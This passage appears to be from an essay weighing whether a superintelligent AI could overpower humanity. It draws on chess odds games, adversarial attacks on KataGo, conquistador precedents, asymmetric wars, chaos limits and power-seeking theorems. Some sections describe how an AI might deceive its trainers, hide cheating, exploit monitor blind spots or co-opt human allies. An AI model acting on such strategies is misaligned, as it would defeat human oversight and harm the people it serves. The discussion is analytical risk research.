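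Practice helps too. Xiong had prepared by playing many one-minute games against Leela playing without its queen. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects online games played with many different handicaps. One reader commented that they had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess before facing Leela without its bishops and knights, one of the largest handicaps, and that they won within nine games. So some handicaps are too large for Leela to overcome, even against a near-beginner.

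Online records probably make Leela look stronger than it is. People who start winning regularly often stop or move on to a smaller handicap, whereas people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Leela moves fast, and its opponents tend to copy its pace although they have more time. The games are unrated, so people may resign early and start again. The post's author guesses in a comment that these effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points. The Jerusalem games avoided most of these problems because the players had a fixed schedule, plenty of time and a reason to fight for every half-point.

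Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the Leela bots, also points out that a handicap matters less between weak players. He thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, but perhaps only 50 to an average eight-year-old, because children give away pieces so often. For the same reason, titotal's father could play without his queen and still beat titotal as a child. An advantage in resources is worth little to people who don't know how to use it, and nobody has experience using one against a superintelligence.

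### Weak programs that beat superhuman Go players

A weaker chess player can win by starting with more pieces, but researchers found a way for weak Go players to beat superhuman programs without any head start. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The researchers trained an opposing program, the "adversary", by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo.

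The adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

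People can use the same trick. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would almost certainly beat any opponent.

KataGo's developers responded by including such positions in its training, and KataGo learned to beat the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

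| Defence | Positions searched per move | Wins for a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained in turn | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker with the 91% win rate used a new trick unrelated to rings, while the other attackers in the table all used variants of the ring attack. The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker that won 81% of its games when the defender searched 512 positions won only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took few resources. But they could always train a new attacker that worked, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defender.

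These results contradict the idea that a player who is much better overall must also be better against every opponent. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. A superintelligence might likewise have a weakness that people could exploit. But the researchers needed an enormous number of practice games to find KataGo's weakness, and they played them against a copy that could not learn from its defeats. Developers could study a copy of an AI this way before releasing it, but once a conflict had begun, the AI could change its behaviour after the first surprise. KataGo also cannot understand a warning in words. People can easily explain to a beginner how to avoid the ring attack, and a more general AI could presumably take the same advice.

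The weakness could also help a superintelligence. If people relied on other AI systems to watch it, those systems might have blind spots too, and the superintelligence would probably be better than people at finding them.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In chess and Go, nobody can persuade the opponent's pieces to change sides. The history of conquest shows how much difference that can make. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, describes three commanders of the early sixteenth century who won against enormous odds:

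- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he had conquered the Aztec empire, which had several million people.
- Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He met the emperor under a promise of peace, took him hostage and ruled through him for months.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

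Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy. He thinks the commanders were better at diplomacy mainly because they had more experience with such expeditions. If a small advantage was enough for them, he argues, an AI might take over without astonishing weapons or the power to persuade anyone of anything.

Local allies did most of the fighting in Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes military takeover as a "diplomatic process" in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with the peoples who had helped them. An AI might similarly begin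 as an adviser to one human faction and end up in charge of it.

Disease complicates the comparison. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits the fall of the Aztec capital as much to smallpox as to military resources and strategy. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the previous emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, that the Aztecs still defended their capital with a huge army, and that Afonso had no help from disease. He argues that Cortés would still have been vastly outnumbered even if an epidemic had removed 90% of the Aztecs' strength. But a society that loses most of its people and leaders may lose far more than 90% of its ability to organise a defence.

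Research on European expansion supports Kokotajlo's emphasis on allies more than his emphasis on technology. *Myths of military revolution*, an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, argues that military innovations contributed little to this expansion before the Industrial Revolution. It credits local support and, above all, the Europeans' deference to powerful states. If so, the Europeans succeeded partly by avoiding fights they would have lost.

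Kokotajlo also chose his cases because they were successes. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, and found Afonso by looking for a third example. When a listener asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said Cortés and Pizarro had nearly met the same fate. The three cases show that a tiny force can sometimes conquer a large society, but not how often. The conquerors were also no more intelligent than the people they defeated, so the cases are evidence about experience, timing and alliances rather than a lead in intelligence.

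### Wars won by the weaker side

*How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), by the political scientist Arreguín-Toft, gives better statistics on how often the side with fewer resources wins. It covers wars since 1800 in which one side had at least ten times the material power of the other, measured as population multiplied by the size of the armed forces.

In his later book of the same title, Arreguín-Toft extends the data to 2003 and finds that the weaker side won 28.5% of 200 such wars. Its share of wins rose from 11.8% in 1800–1849 to 20.5% in 1850–1899, 34.9% in 1900–1949 and 51.2% in 1950–1999.

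Arreguín-Toft explains the results by how the two sides' strategies interact. If both fight direct battles, the stronger side wins quickly through its numbers. If the weaker side avoids battle and fights as guerrillas, the war drags on until the stronger side loses patience. Andrew Mack argued earlier that the weaker side wins because it has more at stake. Arreguín-Toft thinks this explains some cases, but he points out that great powers often persuade themselves that a distant war is vital to them. He adds that Mack's theory cannot explain why the results changed over time.

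These figures show that resources alone do not settle wars, but they give much less support to the idea that an AI could conquer humanity. A tenfold advantage in Arreguín-Toft's measure is smaller than it sounds, because a country needs only 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent to have one (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10). A newly built AI would be much further behind humanity than that. The weaker side also often won by making a foreign army go home, as North Vietnam did with the United States, which it never ruled. People fighting to keep control of their own future could not withdraw in this way, and would presumably give up less easily.

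Guerrillas also need a refuge and a population that supports them. An AI's equivalent would be the protected hardware and human allies that Karnofsky expects it to find. If an AI gained control, humans would become the weaker side, and the same record suggests that they might make it hard for the AI to rule. But the guerrillas in these wars faced human armies, which could not watch everyone at once.

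### What carries over from chess

Chess players can both see the whole board and know when the game has begun, but an AI could prepare while people still believed it was working for them. One reader told titotal that a hostile AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest, and that detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence. titotal's argument applies best when people discover the AI early. Humans can conceal things too, for example by giving an AI a staged chance to escape and watching what it does.

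Chess players only lose pieces as the game goes on, except that a pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become a queen. An AI could keep adding to its resources, as Karnofsky describes, so a disadvantage that looked hopeless at first might be much smaller months later. It could also invent new technology, whereas a chess player can't invent a new piece. titotal accepts that secrecy, betrayal and new technology would all favour the more intelligent side.

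Chess players also take turns. Leela has to wait for its opponent to move, however fast it calculates. Even so, its advantage grew by about 600 points when the humans had less time. A fast AI in the real world could act many times before people decided on their first response. People could restore something like turns by requiring human approval for important actions, but only where they controlled the systems that carried out those actions.

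An AI attempting a takeover would have less opportunity to practise than the Leela bots had, which favours the humans, at least at first. By December 2025, the bots had played more than a million odds games, and their developers could adjust them whenever they did badly. The AI could rehearse in simulations or on small frauds and break-ins, but a serious attempt that failed would probably expose it.

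The starting positions are also far more unequal than in any odds game. Humans would begin with nearly all the world's soldiers, factories and money, and the AI would depend on humans for electricity. The AI's best chance would be to reduce the human advantage before anyone started to use it.

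## Where extra intelligence helps little

Leela can win odds games because in chess there is nearly always a better move for a stronger player to find. Some activities leave much less room for improvement, and in those a superintelligence would do little better than a competent person. If gaining and keeping power were like that, premise 2 would fail even for an AI with plenty of money and machines.

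### Headroom

Grace calls the room for improvement above human performance "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, because any careful adult can force a draw against a perfect player. She describes three kinds of task with little headroom. In the first, people already come close to the best possible result, as with solving a Rubik's cube. In the second, people already get most of the value. Forks are about 95% as good as forks can be, so a machine that improved them twice as fast as human designers would add little. The third kind is so hard that nobody can do it well, such as forecasting the weather far ahead.

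AI has a lot of room to outperform people where people use poor methods. Calculators were bound to beat people at arithmetic, because people can keep only a few digits in their heads. Grace notices that she thinks about macroeconomics with her intuitions about water, which is presumably not the best method. AI also has a lot of room to outperform people in work where speed is valuable and thinking takes up most of the time.

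In contests such as chess or litigation, extra skill keeps helping however good both sides already are, because the result depends on being better than the opponent. Power is largely a contest, which suggests that a superintelligence would have plenty of room to outperform people in gaining it. But Grace also imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, and verdicts staying much the same. An AI's skill in a contest gives it an advantage over people only if they have nothing comparable on their side. Grace guesses that AI has a lot of room to outperform people overall, but she considers the question open.

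### Forecasting a chaotic system

A system is chaotic when tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. In Heninger's (2023) pinball example, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disc. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, so an uncertainty the size of an atom has become as large as the disc. No player, however intelligent, could plan the bounces after that.

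The weather is chaotic too. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, a mathematical study of AI weather forecasting, estimates that forecast errors double every 1.5 to 2.3 days, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports. If the error starts at e and a forecast stops being useful when the error reaches E, the forecast lasts

T = τ × log₂(E / e)

days, where τ is the doubling time. With a doubling time of two days, measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely adds 2 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. To see a whole year further ahead, forecasters would need measurements more than 10⁵⁴ times as precise.

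Even 20 days is probably too generous, because errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a 2019 finding by Zhang and colleagues that cutting today's errors in a forecast's starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to only about 15 days. Better instruments cannot remove these errors entirely, because quantum effects put a lower limit on them, and chaos can make this atomic uncertainty visible surprisingly soon, according to AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*.

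Vonich and Hakim challenge the traditional limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted the starting data of 732 forecasts for 2020 to fit the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. But the researchers could make these adjustments only because they already knew the outcome. The same starting data improved forecasts from another model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21% at most, on day four.

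In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting data. The improvement was similar, so part of the earlier gain may have come from offsetting GraphCast's own errors. The two-week limit may be less strict than meteorologists believed, but it is not yet known whether anyone can find such good starting data in time for a real forecast.

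AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the same reasoning to people. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically over less than a second, so even an extremely accurate copy of a brain could soon behave differently from the original. An AI might therefore be unable to test a thousand arguments on a simulated voter and pick the one that works. This is a good objection to stories in which an AI controls history with one perfectly chosen remark, but a weaker one to the claim that AI could persuade people by ordinary means. Chatbots have got people to sign petitions without simulating anyone's brain.

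### Winning without long forecasts

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos made planning useless, humans could not plan either. They can because the world also contains many regularities. To show that an AI could do little better, a critic would need to show that people have already found nearly all of those regularities, which is hard to believe given continuing scientific progress.

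People can also control some systems they cannot predict. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) normally swings chaotically, but vibrating it fast enough holds it upright. Other chaotic situations can be avoided. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* says it is foolish to get into situations that take genius to escape. Another, on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, expects a capable AI to choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. An AI could, for example, build up savings that would be useful whatever happened.

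A competitor also needs to be only a little better than its opponent to win. A general who can forecast the weather one day further ahead than the enemy can choose a better day to attack. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* gives the example of a team video game in which 1,500 extra rating points triple a player's odds of winning. A player 12,000 points ahead would have odds of 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1. The post concludes that an AI needs only to make slightly but consistently better decisions than people to take away all their power.

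That example involves an enormous gap in skill, so it doesn't show what a small gap would do. If an AI had a 52% chance of winning each encounter with people, it would have about an 89% chance of winning most of 1,000 independent encounters. A small advantage therefore adds up, provided the AI can survive its losses.

An AI with few resources might not survive them. Suppose the two sides share 100 units of resources and the loser of each encounter gives the winner one unit, until one side has everything. If the AI starts with k units, its chance of ending up with all 100 is

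(1 − r^k) / (1 − r^100), where r = 0.48 / 0.52.

An AI that starts with one unit has about an 8% chance of winning everything, and one that starts with ten has about a 55% chance. Without any skill advantage, the chances would be 1% and 10%. A slight edge therefore helps an AI a lot if it already controls a tenth of the resources, but a newly built one would probably lose everything before its edge had time to matter. A new AI would do better if it could choose its encounters or start again after a failure.

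### Barak and Edelman's case for human leaders

Barak and Edelman (2022) make the most detailed argument that intelligence has diminishing returns in gaining power. They accept that AI will greatly surpass humans in many fields, but doubt that leadership will be one of them.

They distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal leads to something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a chess game. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over the next decade or taking over the world, requires a strategy that involves many people over years and that nobody can judge confidently until someone has tried it. Events become less predictable the further ahead they are, until a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone with a few simple rules. They see a sign of this in the Swedish army's test scores, which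 are higher for doctors than for members of parliament.

They then imagine two ways for a company to use AI. In one, an AI adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and makes suggestions that people can understand, such as selling at a loss to gain market share, but a human still decides. In the other, an AI chief executive follows a strategy that it can justify only with an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, so the board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see strong evidence that AI will be useful for engineering, less evidence for AI advisers, and little or none for the AI chief executive's elaborate strategies.

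On this view, the relevant contest is between AI systems with long-term goals and humans equipped with short-term AI. For humans to lose control, two things must then be true. Someone must build a powerful AI with long-term goals, and in several key fields only such AIs must be powerful, so that people with short-term AI fall far behind. They accept for the sake of argument that the first will happen, and make six claims against the second:

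1. Better information processing brings less and less benefit as the horizon lengthens.
2. People may be able to extract useful short-term parts from a long-term AI. Checking a solution is also easier than finding one, which is why undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics.
3. An AI's performance may depend on its data and computing power in a fixed way, so it could not improve forever by rewriting its own code.
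4. Learning by trial and error may become exponentially harder as tasks get longer. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.6% of attempts at a 100-step task reach the reward.
5. Developers will train some powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word.
6. Such training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal is connected with the short-term objective.

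They illustrate the last point with GPT-3, an early language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word of human text. If the model wrote "blah" over and over, the first few repetitions would be very unlikely, but after ten or so the next word would be easy to predict. A model that maximized its total prediction score could write "blah" forever, because the easy later predictions would make up for the early losses, but GPT-3 doesn't do this.

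Grace also argues that AI tools can reduce an AI agent's advantage over humans. An AI that makes pictures on its own would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who also had AI tools. She thinks AI agents would keep an advantage in quick work. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic can use it while shopping, when other people won't bother to get out a calculator. They will get one out for a large financial decision, and the advantage disappears. So people with AI tools might plan a budget well but respond badly to an attack that unfolds in seconds.

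Chess shows that such a partnership may not last. Barak and Edelman note in a footnote that teams of humans and engines consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since engines became much stronger, presumably because the human would no longer contribute anything. Chess is a short-term task in their sense, so this doesn't refute their argument, but the argument holds only if long-term decisions remain different from chess as AI improves.

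### Replies to Barak and Edelman

AI Impacts accepts part of the argument but corrects the first claim. Good rules of thumb for a chaotic world can be very hard to find, so reaching the best possible performance may still take great intelligence. Each increase in intelligence does help less than the one before. That could make an AI's lead smaller than one might expect, but AI Impacts sees no reason to think it would be close to zero.

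Readers on LessWrong raised other objections. One compared how much people and machines can read. Jeff Bezos might have read 1,000 pages of reports a day while running Amazon, while an AI could take in perhaps 30 million times as much of the company's data. If Bezos relied on AI advisers to digest it all, they would in effect make most of the decisions, and a human chief executive who approved whatever they recommended would not be much of a safeguard.

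Barak replied in the discussion that people choose leaders largely because they trust them to share their interests, and that an AI would have to overcome a good deal of prejudice. If so, voters and boards would probably be slow to appoint an AI. Their reluctance would give less protection against an AI that works through a human front man, as another reader suggested, or one that hacks into the systems it wants and needs no ten-year strategy.

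The distinction between short-term and long-term work is also less clear than it looks, because science can require long-term strategy even though the finished paper is easy to judge. A reader of the authors' blog gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving it long before anyone knew whether the outline would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof.

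The most important reply, to the sixth claim, is that a system trained only on short tasks may still acquire long-term goals. One commenter described two ways this could happen.

Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and scores it on how well the software seems to work in the first hour. The AI might learn to hide complaints or fake the records. Weeks later the company discovers this and penalises it in the next round of training. The AI could learn to stop cheating, but it could also learn to cheat only in ways nobody will ever discover. In that case it would have to care about what people find out weeks or years later, so the company would have accidentally given it a longer-term goal.

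The other possibility is that an AI picks up some long-term goal by chance during training. If it understands its situation, it has a reason to do its short tasks well, because otherwise training might change the goal. Its good results would then look just like those of an AI that cared only about the tasks. The commenter gave a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem that resists simple fixes.

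Barak answered that a company would not give everything to one AI. It would use separate systems to propose, write and test the software, each with its own measurable target. The commenter thought this would help, but compared it to people with no technical knowledge overseeing the senior engineers who build Amazon. Edelman added that hidden goals would have to arise extremely consistently, not just occasionally, to support the second hypothesis. He is right that people could defend themselves if most powerful AIs had only short-term goals. But people would need to know which AIs those were, and they couldn't tell from good behaviour during training.

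### Long tasks and AI-run businesses

When Barak and Edelman wrote, trial-and-error training had worked well mainly in games. AI agents can now do much longer tasks than they could then. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) stresses that this length is the time a human expert would need, not the time an agent can work unattended.

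GPT-4, from 2023, had a time horizon of four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks.

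In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks, including much longer ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, task length would grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. However, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are several times shorter than those they complete half the time.

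This progress makes it harder to argue that AI will be confined to small tasks. But a week of programming that ends with an automatic test is still a short-term task in Barak and Edelman's sense. The new results are much worse where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article's explanation fits the fourth claim well: trial-and-error training is hard to apply when success is slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

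Running a business requires more of this kind of judgement. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's report, *Project Vend* (2025), the model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. In a later trial with newer models, the losses mostly stopped, but staff could still talk the AI into bad deals.

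Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000.

These results show that the models of 2025 and early 2026 were poor managers, but not that extra intelligence is of little use to a manager. The shop lost money on metal cubes because of a mistake that a sensible human shopkeeper would have avoided, not because of chaos. The simulation also apparently leaves a lot of room for improvement, since $63,000 is almost eight times what Opus 4.6 made. A fairer test of Barak and Edelman's claim would have an AI-run company compete with a human-run one for several years, with the same AI engineers available to both.

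### Work that has to wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) what limits the benefits of having far more intelligence. He names five things:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take time.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
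- **Complexity and chaos.** Even a very powerful AI could predict some systems only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Human institutions.** Laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits all slow things down.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei thinks intelligence can loosen most of these limits over time, for example by designing better experiments, but not the laws of physics. He expects powerful AI to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. That would be a large speed-up, but only about tenfold, even though he imagines millions of AI systems that think much faster than people.

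Faster thinking saves little time when most of a task is waiting. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two for thinking and eight for trials. If AI does the thinking 1,000 times faster, the drug still takes just over eight years. At the same speed, a mathematical proof that would otherwise take ten years of pure thought would take less than four days.

In 2022, Grace expected progress to differ between fields. She imagined a brief golden age of science that is "lightning fast" only where thinking had been the main obstacle, and so not in medicine. Mathematics in 2026 seemed to fit this pattern, since mathematicians need no laboratory and a computer can check a formal proof without an experiment. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model produced solutions or progress on 372 problems.

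Extra intelligence would also help more with some routes to power than with others. Hacking is like mathematics, because an AI can copy a computer system, attack the copy and start again as often as it likes. Developing new weapons, robots and chip factories is more like medicine, because it depends on slow physical work. A superintelligence might design a better factory quickly, but it would still have to wait for builders to pour the concrete and install the machines.

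Part of Amodei's list applies less well to a hostile AI, because he was writing about the good that AI could do and assumed that it would respect the law and avoid harming people. An AI attempting a takeover could skip the clinical trials and forge the building permits. But it still could not tell by reasoning alone whether its weapons would work.

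## Why an AI would seek power at all

Money, weapons and stolen passwords are useful to an AI only if they serve one of its goals. Premise 3 is that at least one very capable system will have goals that give it reason to subordinate humans. Some of the best-known critics think the argument fails at this premise, because they see no reason for a machine to want power.

### No instinct to dominate

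In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They write that intelligence does not produce that drive "any more than horns do". They attribute the drive to a survival instinct that AI never had to evolve. LeCun writes, in a passage quoted in *The selfish machine*, that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", so intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

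The psychologist Steven Pinker takes a similar view. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he treats climate change and nuclear war as real challenges and subjugation by AI as a more dubious one. He argues that being clever is different from wanting something, and that humans are both clever and competitive because they evolved by natural selection, which is a competition.

This weakens the gorilla comparison, since natural selection produced both humans and gorillas. But people took over the gorillas' forests because they wanted timber and farmland, not because they wanted to rule gorillas. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Stephen Hawking's version of this point, in which the builder of a hydroelectric dam floods an anthill without hating ants.

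Premise 3 therefore doesn't require a hostile AI, only one that doesn't care enough about people and has a use for something they depend on or control, such as land, electricity or the AI's own off switch.

### Any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom, like Zador, LeCun and Pinker, separates intelligence from goals. His orthogonality thesis, which *Arguing orthogonality published form* quotes, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal (one that an agent values for its own sake). A superintelligence might want to cure diseases, or only to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Both camps therefore agree that intelligence doesn't bring ambition, but Bostrom adds that it doesn't bring kindness either.

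The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that Bostrom's definition of intelligence is too narrow. They accept that skill at finding means to ends can be combined with any goal, but argue that an AI would threaten humanity only if it could also reflect on its goals and revise them. They think such a system would seek ethical coherence and might give up an absurd or cruel goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history had this broader kind of intelligence and still threatened large parts of humanity. An AI might also work out what morality requires but have no motivation to act on it.

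Still, the thesis is only about what is possible, so it gives no reason to think that a particular AI will have bad goals, just as the fact that a clever person could be a murderer gives no reason to think that a particular clever person is one. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires might be random, but notes the fair objection that a system trained for some task seems more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might want.

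### Useful for almost anything

The argument that AIs with arbitrary goals would seek power rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Stephen Omohundro proposed it in 2008 and Bostrom developed it in 2012. The means Bostrom lists are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An AI that only wanted to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or rent computers, and it would have to stay switched on to keep proving theorems. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

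This answers Zador and LeCun, because an AI without a survival instinct could still want to survive just to finish its work. But a means can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't trying to become a billionaire, since it would take a lot of time and he would probably fail. Some people object that these drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

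Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve most goals.
- Most intelligent agents would in fact pursue power.
- They would pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim is much stronger than the one before. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people don't want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that countries seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people who live elsewhere.

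Some items on Bostrom's list are also more doubtful than others. Peter Salib, whose work Bales and colleagues discuss, points out that an AI might be unable to control the goals of an improved successor. An AI with this alignment problem of its own might prefer not to improve itself. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

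### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to replace these intuitions with mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with some reward, and always makes the best possible choice. They ask which choices are best under most ways of assigning rewards to the states.

A small decision tree shows the idea:

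```
start ──── switch off ──── A
  │
  └─────── stay on ──┬──── B
                     ├──── C
                     └──── D
```

Suppose the agent stays forever in whichever final state it reaches, and values the four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. State A, which it reaches by switching itself off, has the highest value in 6 of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, or 75%, the agent does better by staying on. Staying on is better more often because it can lead to any of three states, while switching off leads to only one, even though none of these goals has anything to do with survival.

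The proof pairs each goal that ranks A first, and so favours switching off, with one that favours staying on, by exchanging the values of A and B. The goals that rank C or D first are left over, and they also favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose one branch contains a copy of everything another offers, and neither branch leads into the other. Then, for any starting rewards, at least half of the rearrangements of those rewards that favour one branch over the other favour the larger branch.

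They also define power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the total reward the agent can get from state s onwards if it always makes the best choice. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which it can no longer influence. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards, and E is the average over possible goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2 and staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

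The theorem covers perfect decision-makers in finite environments that they can fully observe, whereas real systems make mistakes and have incomplete information. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over, and they conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. But they say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power, as they define it, would disempower anyone else. They also note that designers usually try to choose good goals, so the proportion of possible goals that favor seeking power is not the probability that a real system would seek it.

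### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad challenges the counting with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single state A with ten harmless states in which the AI is asleep to the world and counts sheep. The AI can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If all 13 final states are equally likely to be the best one, the best state is in Dreamland for 10 out of 13 goals, or about 77%.

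If that result is right, people could easily fix the danger by offering every AI a large enough Dreamland. If it is wrong, that is presumably because a sensible agent would see little difference between one Dreamland state and another. But then we can't judge how attractive a branch is by counting its states, and we can't rely on the original result as a prediction. I think this is the best objection to treating the theorem as evidence about real machines.

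Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent may not easily have had the rearranged goal. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. A person with the opposite preference is possible, but his upbringing made him very unlikely to become that person, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of bad options doesn't make it any likelier. Training similarly favours some goals over others. How strongly it does so is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't answer.

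Thorstad is optimistic that a slightly misaligned AI wouldn't seize power. An AI that valued green tea a little too much, he writes, wouldn't overthrow anyone to get more of it. He also told GPT-4o, an old language model by 2026, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Grace points out that image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave the nose off a face, as a child drawing from memory might. If AI learned human values as well as it has learned faces, the remaining errors might be harmless.

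These are reasons to doubt that small mistakes in training must end in catastrophe. The conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence, though, because a system can know the right answer without acting on it. Rendall and colleagues point to systems that knowingly broke rules to get reward. Grace also makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to share its trainers' values, since its real goals could be almost anything.

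### Random desires

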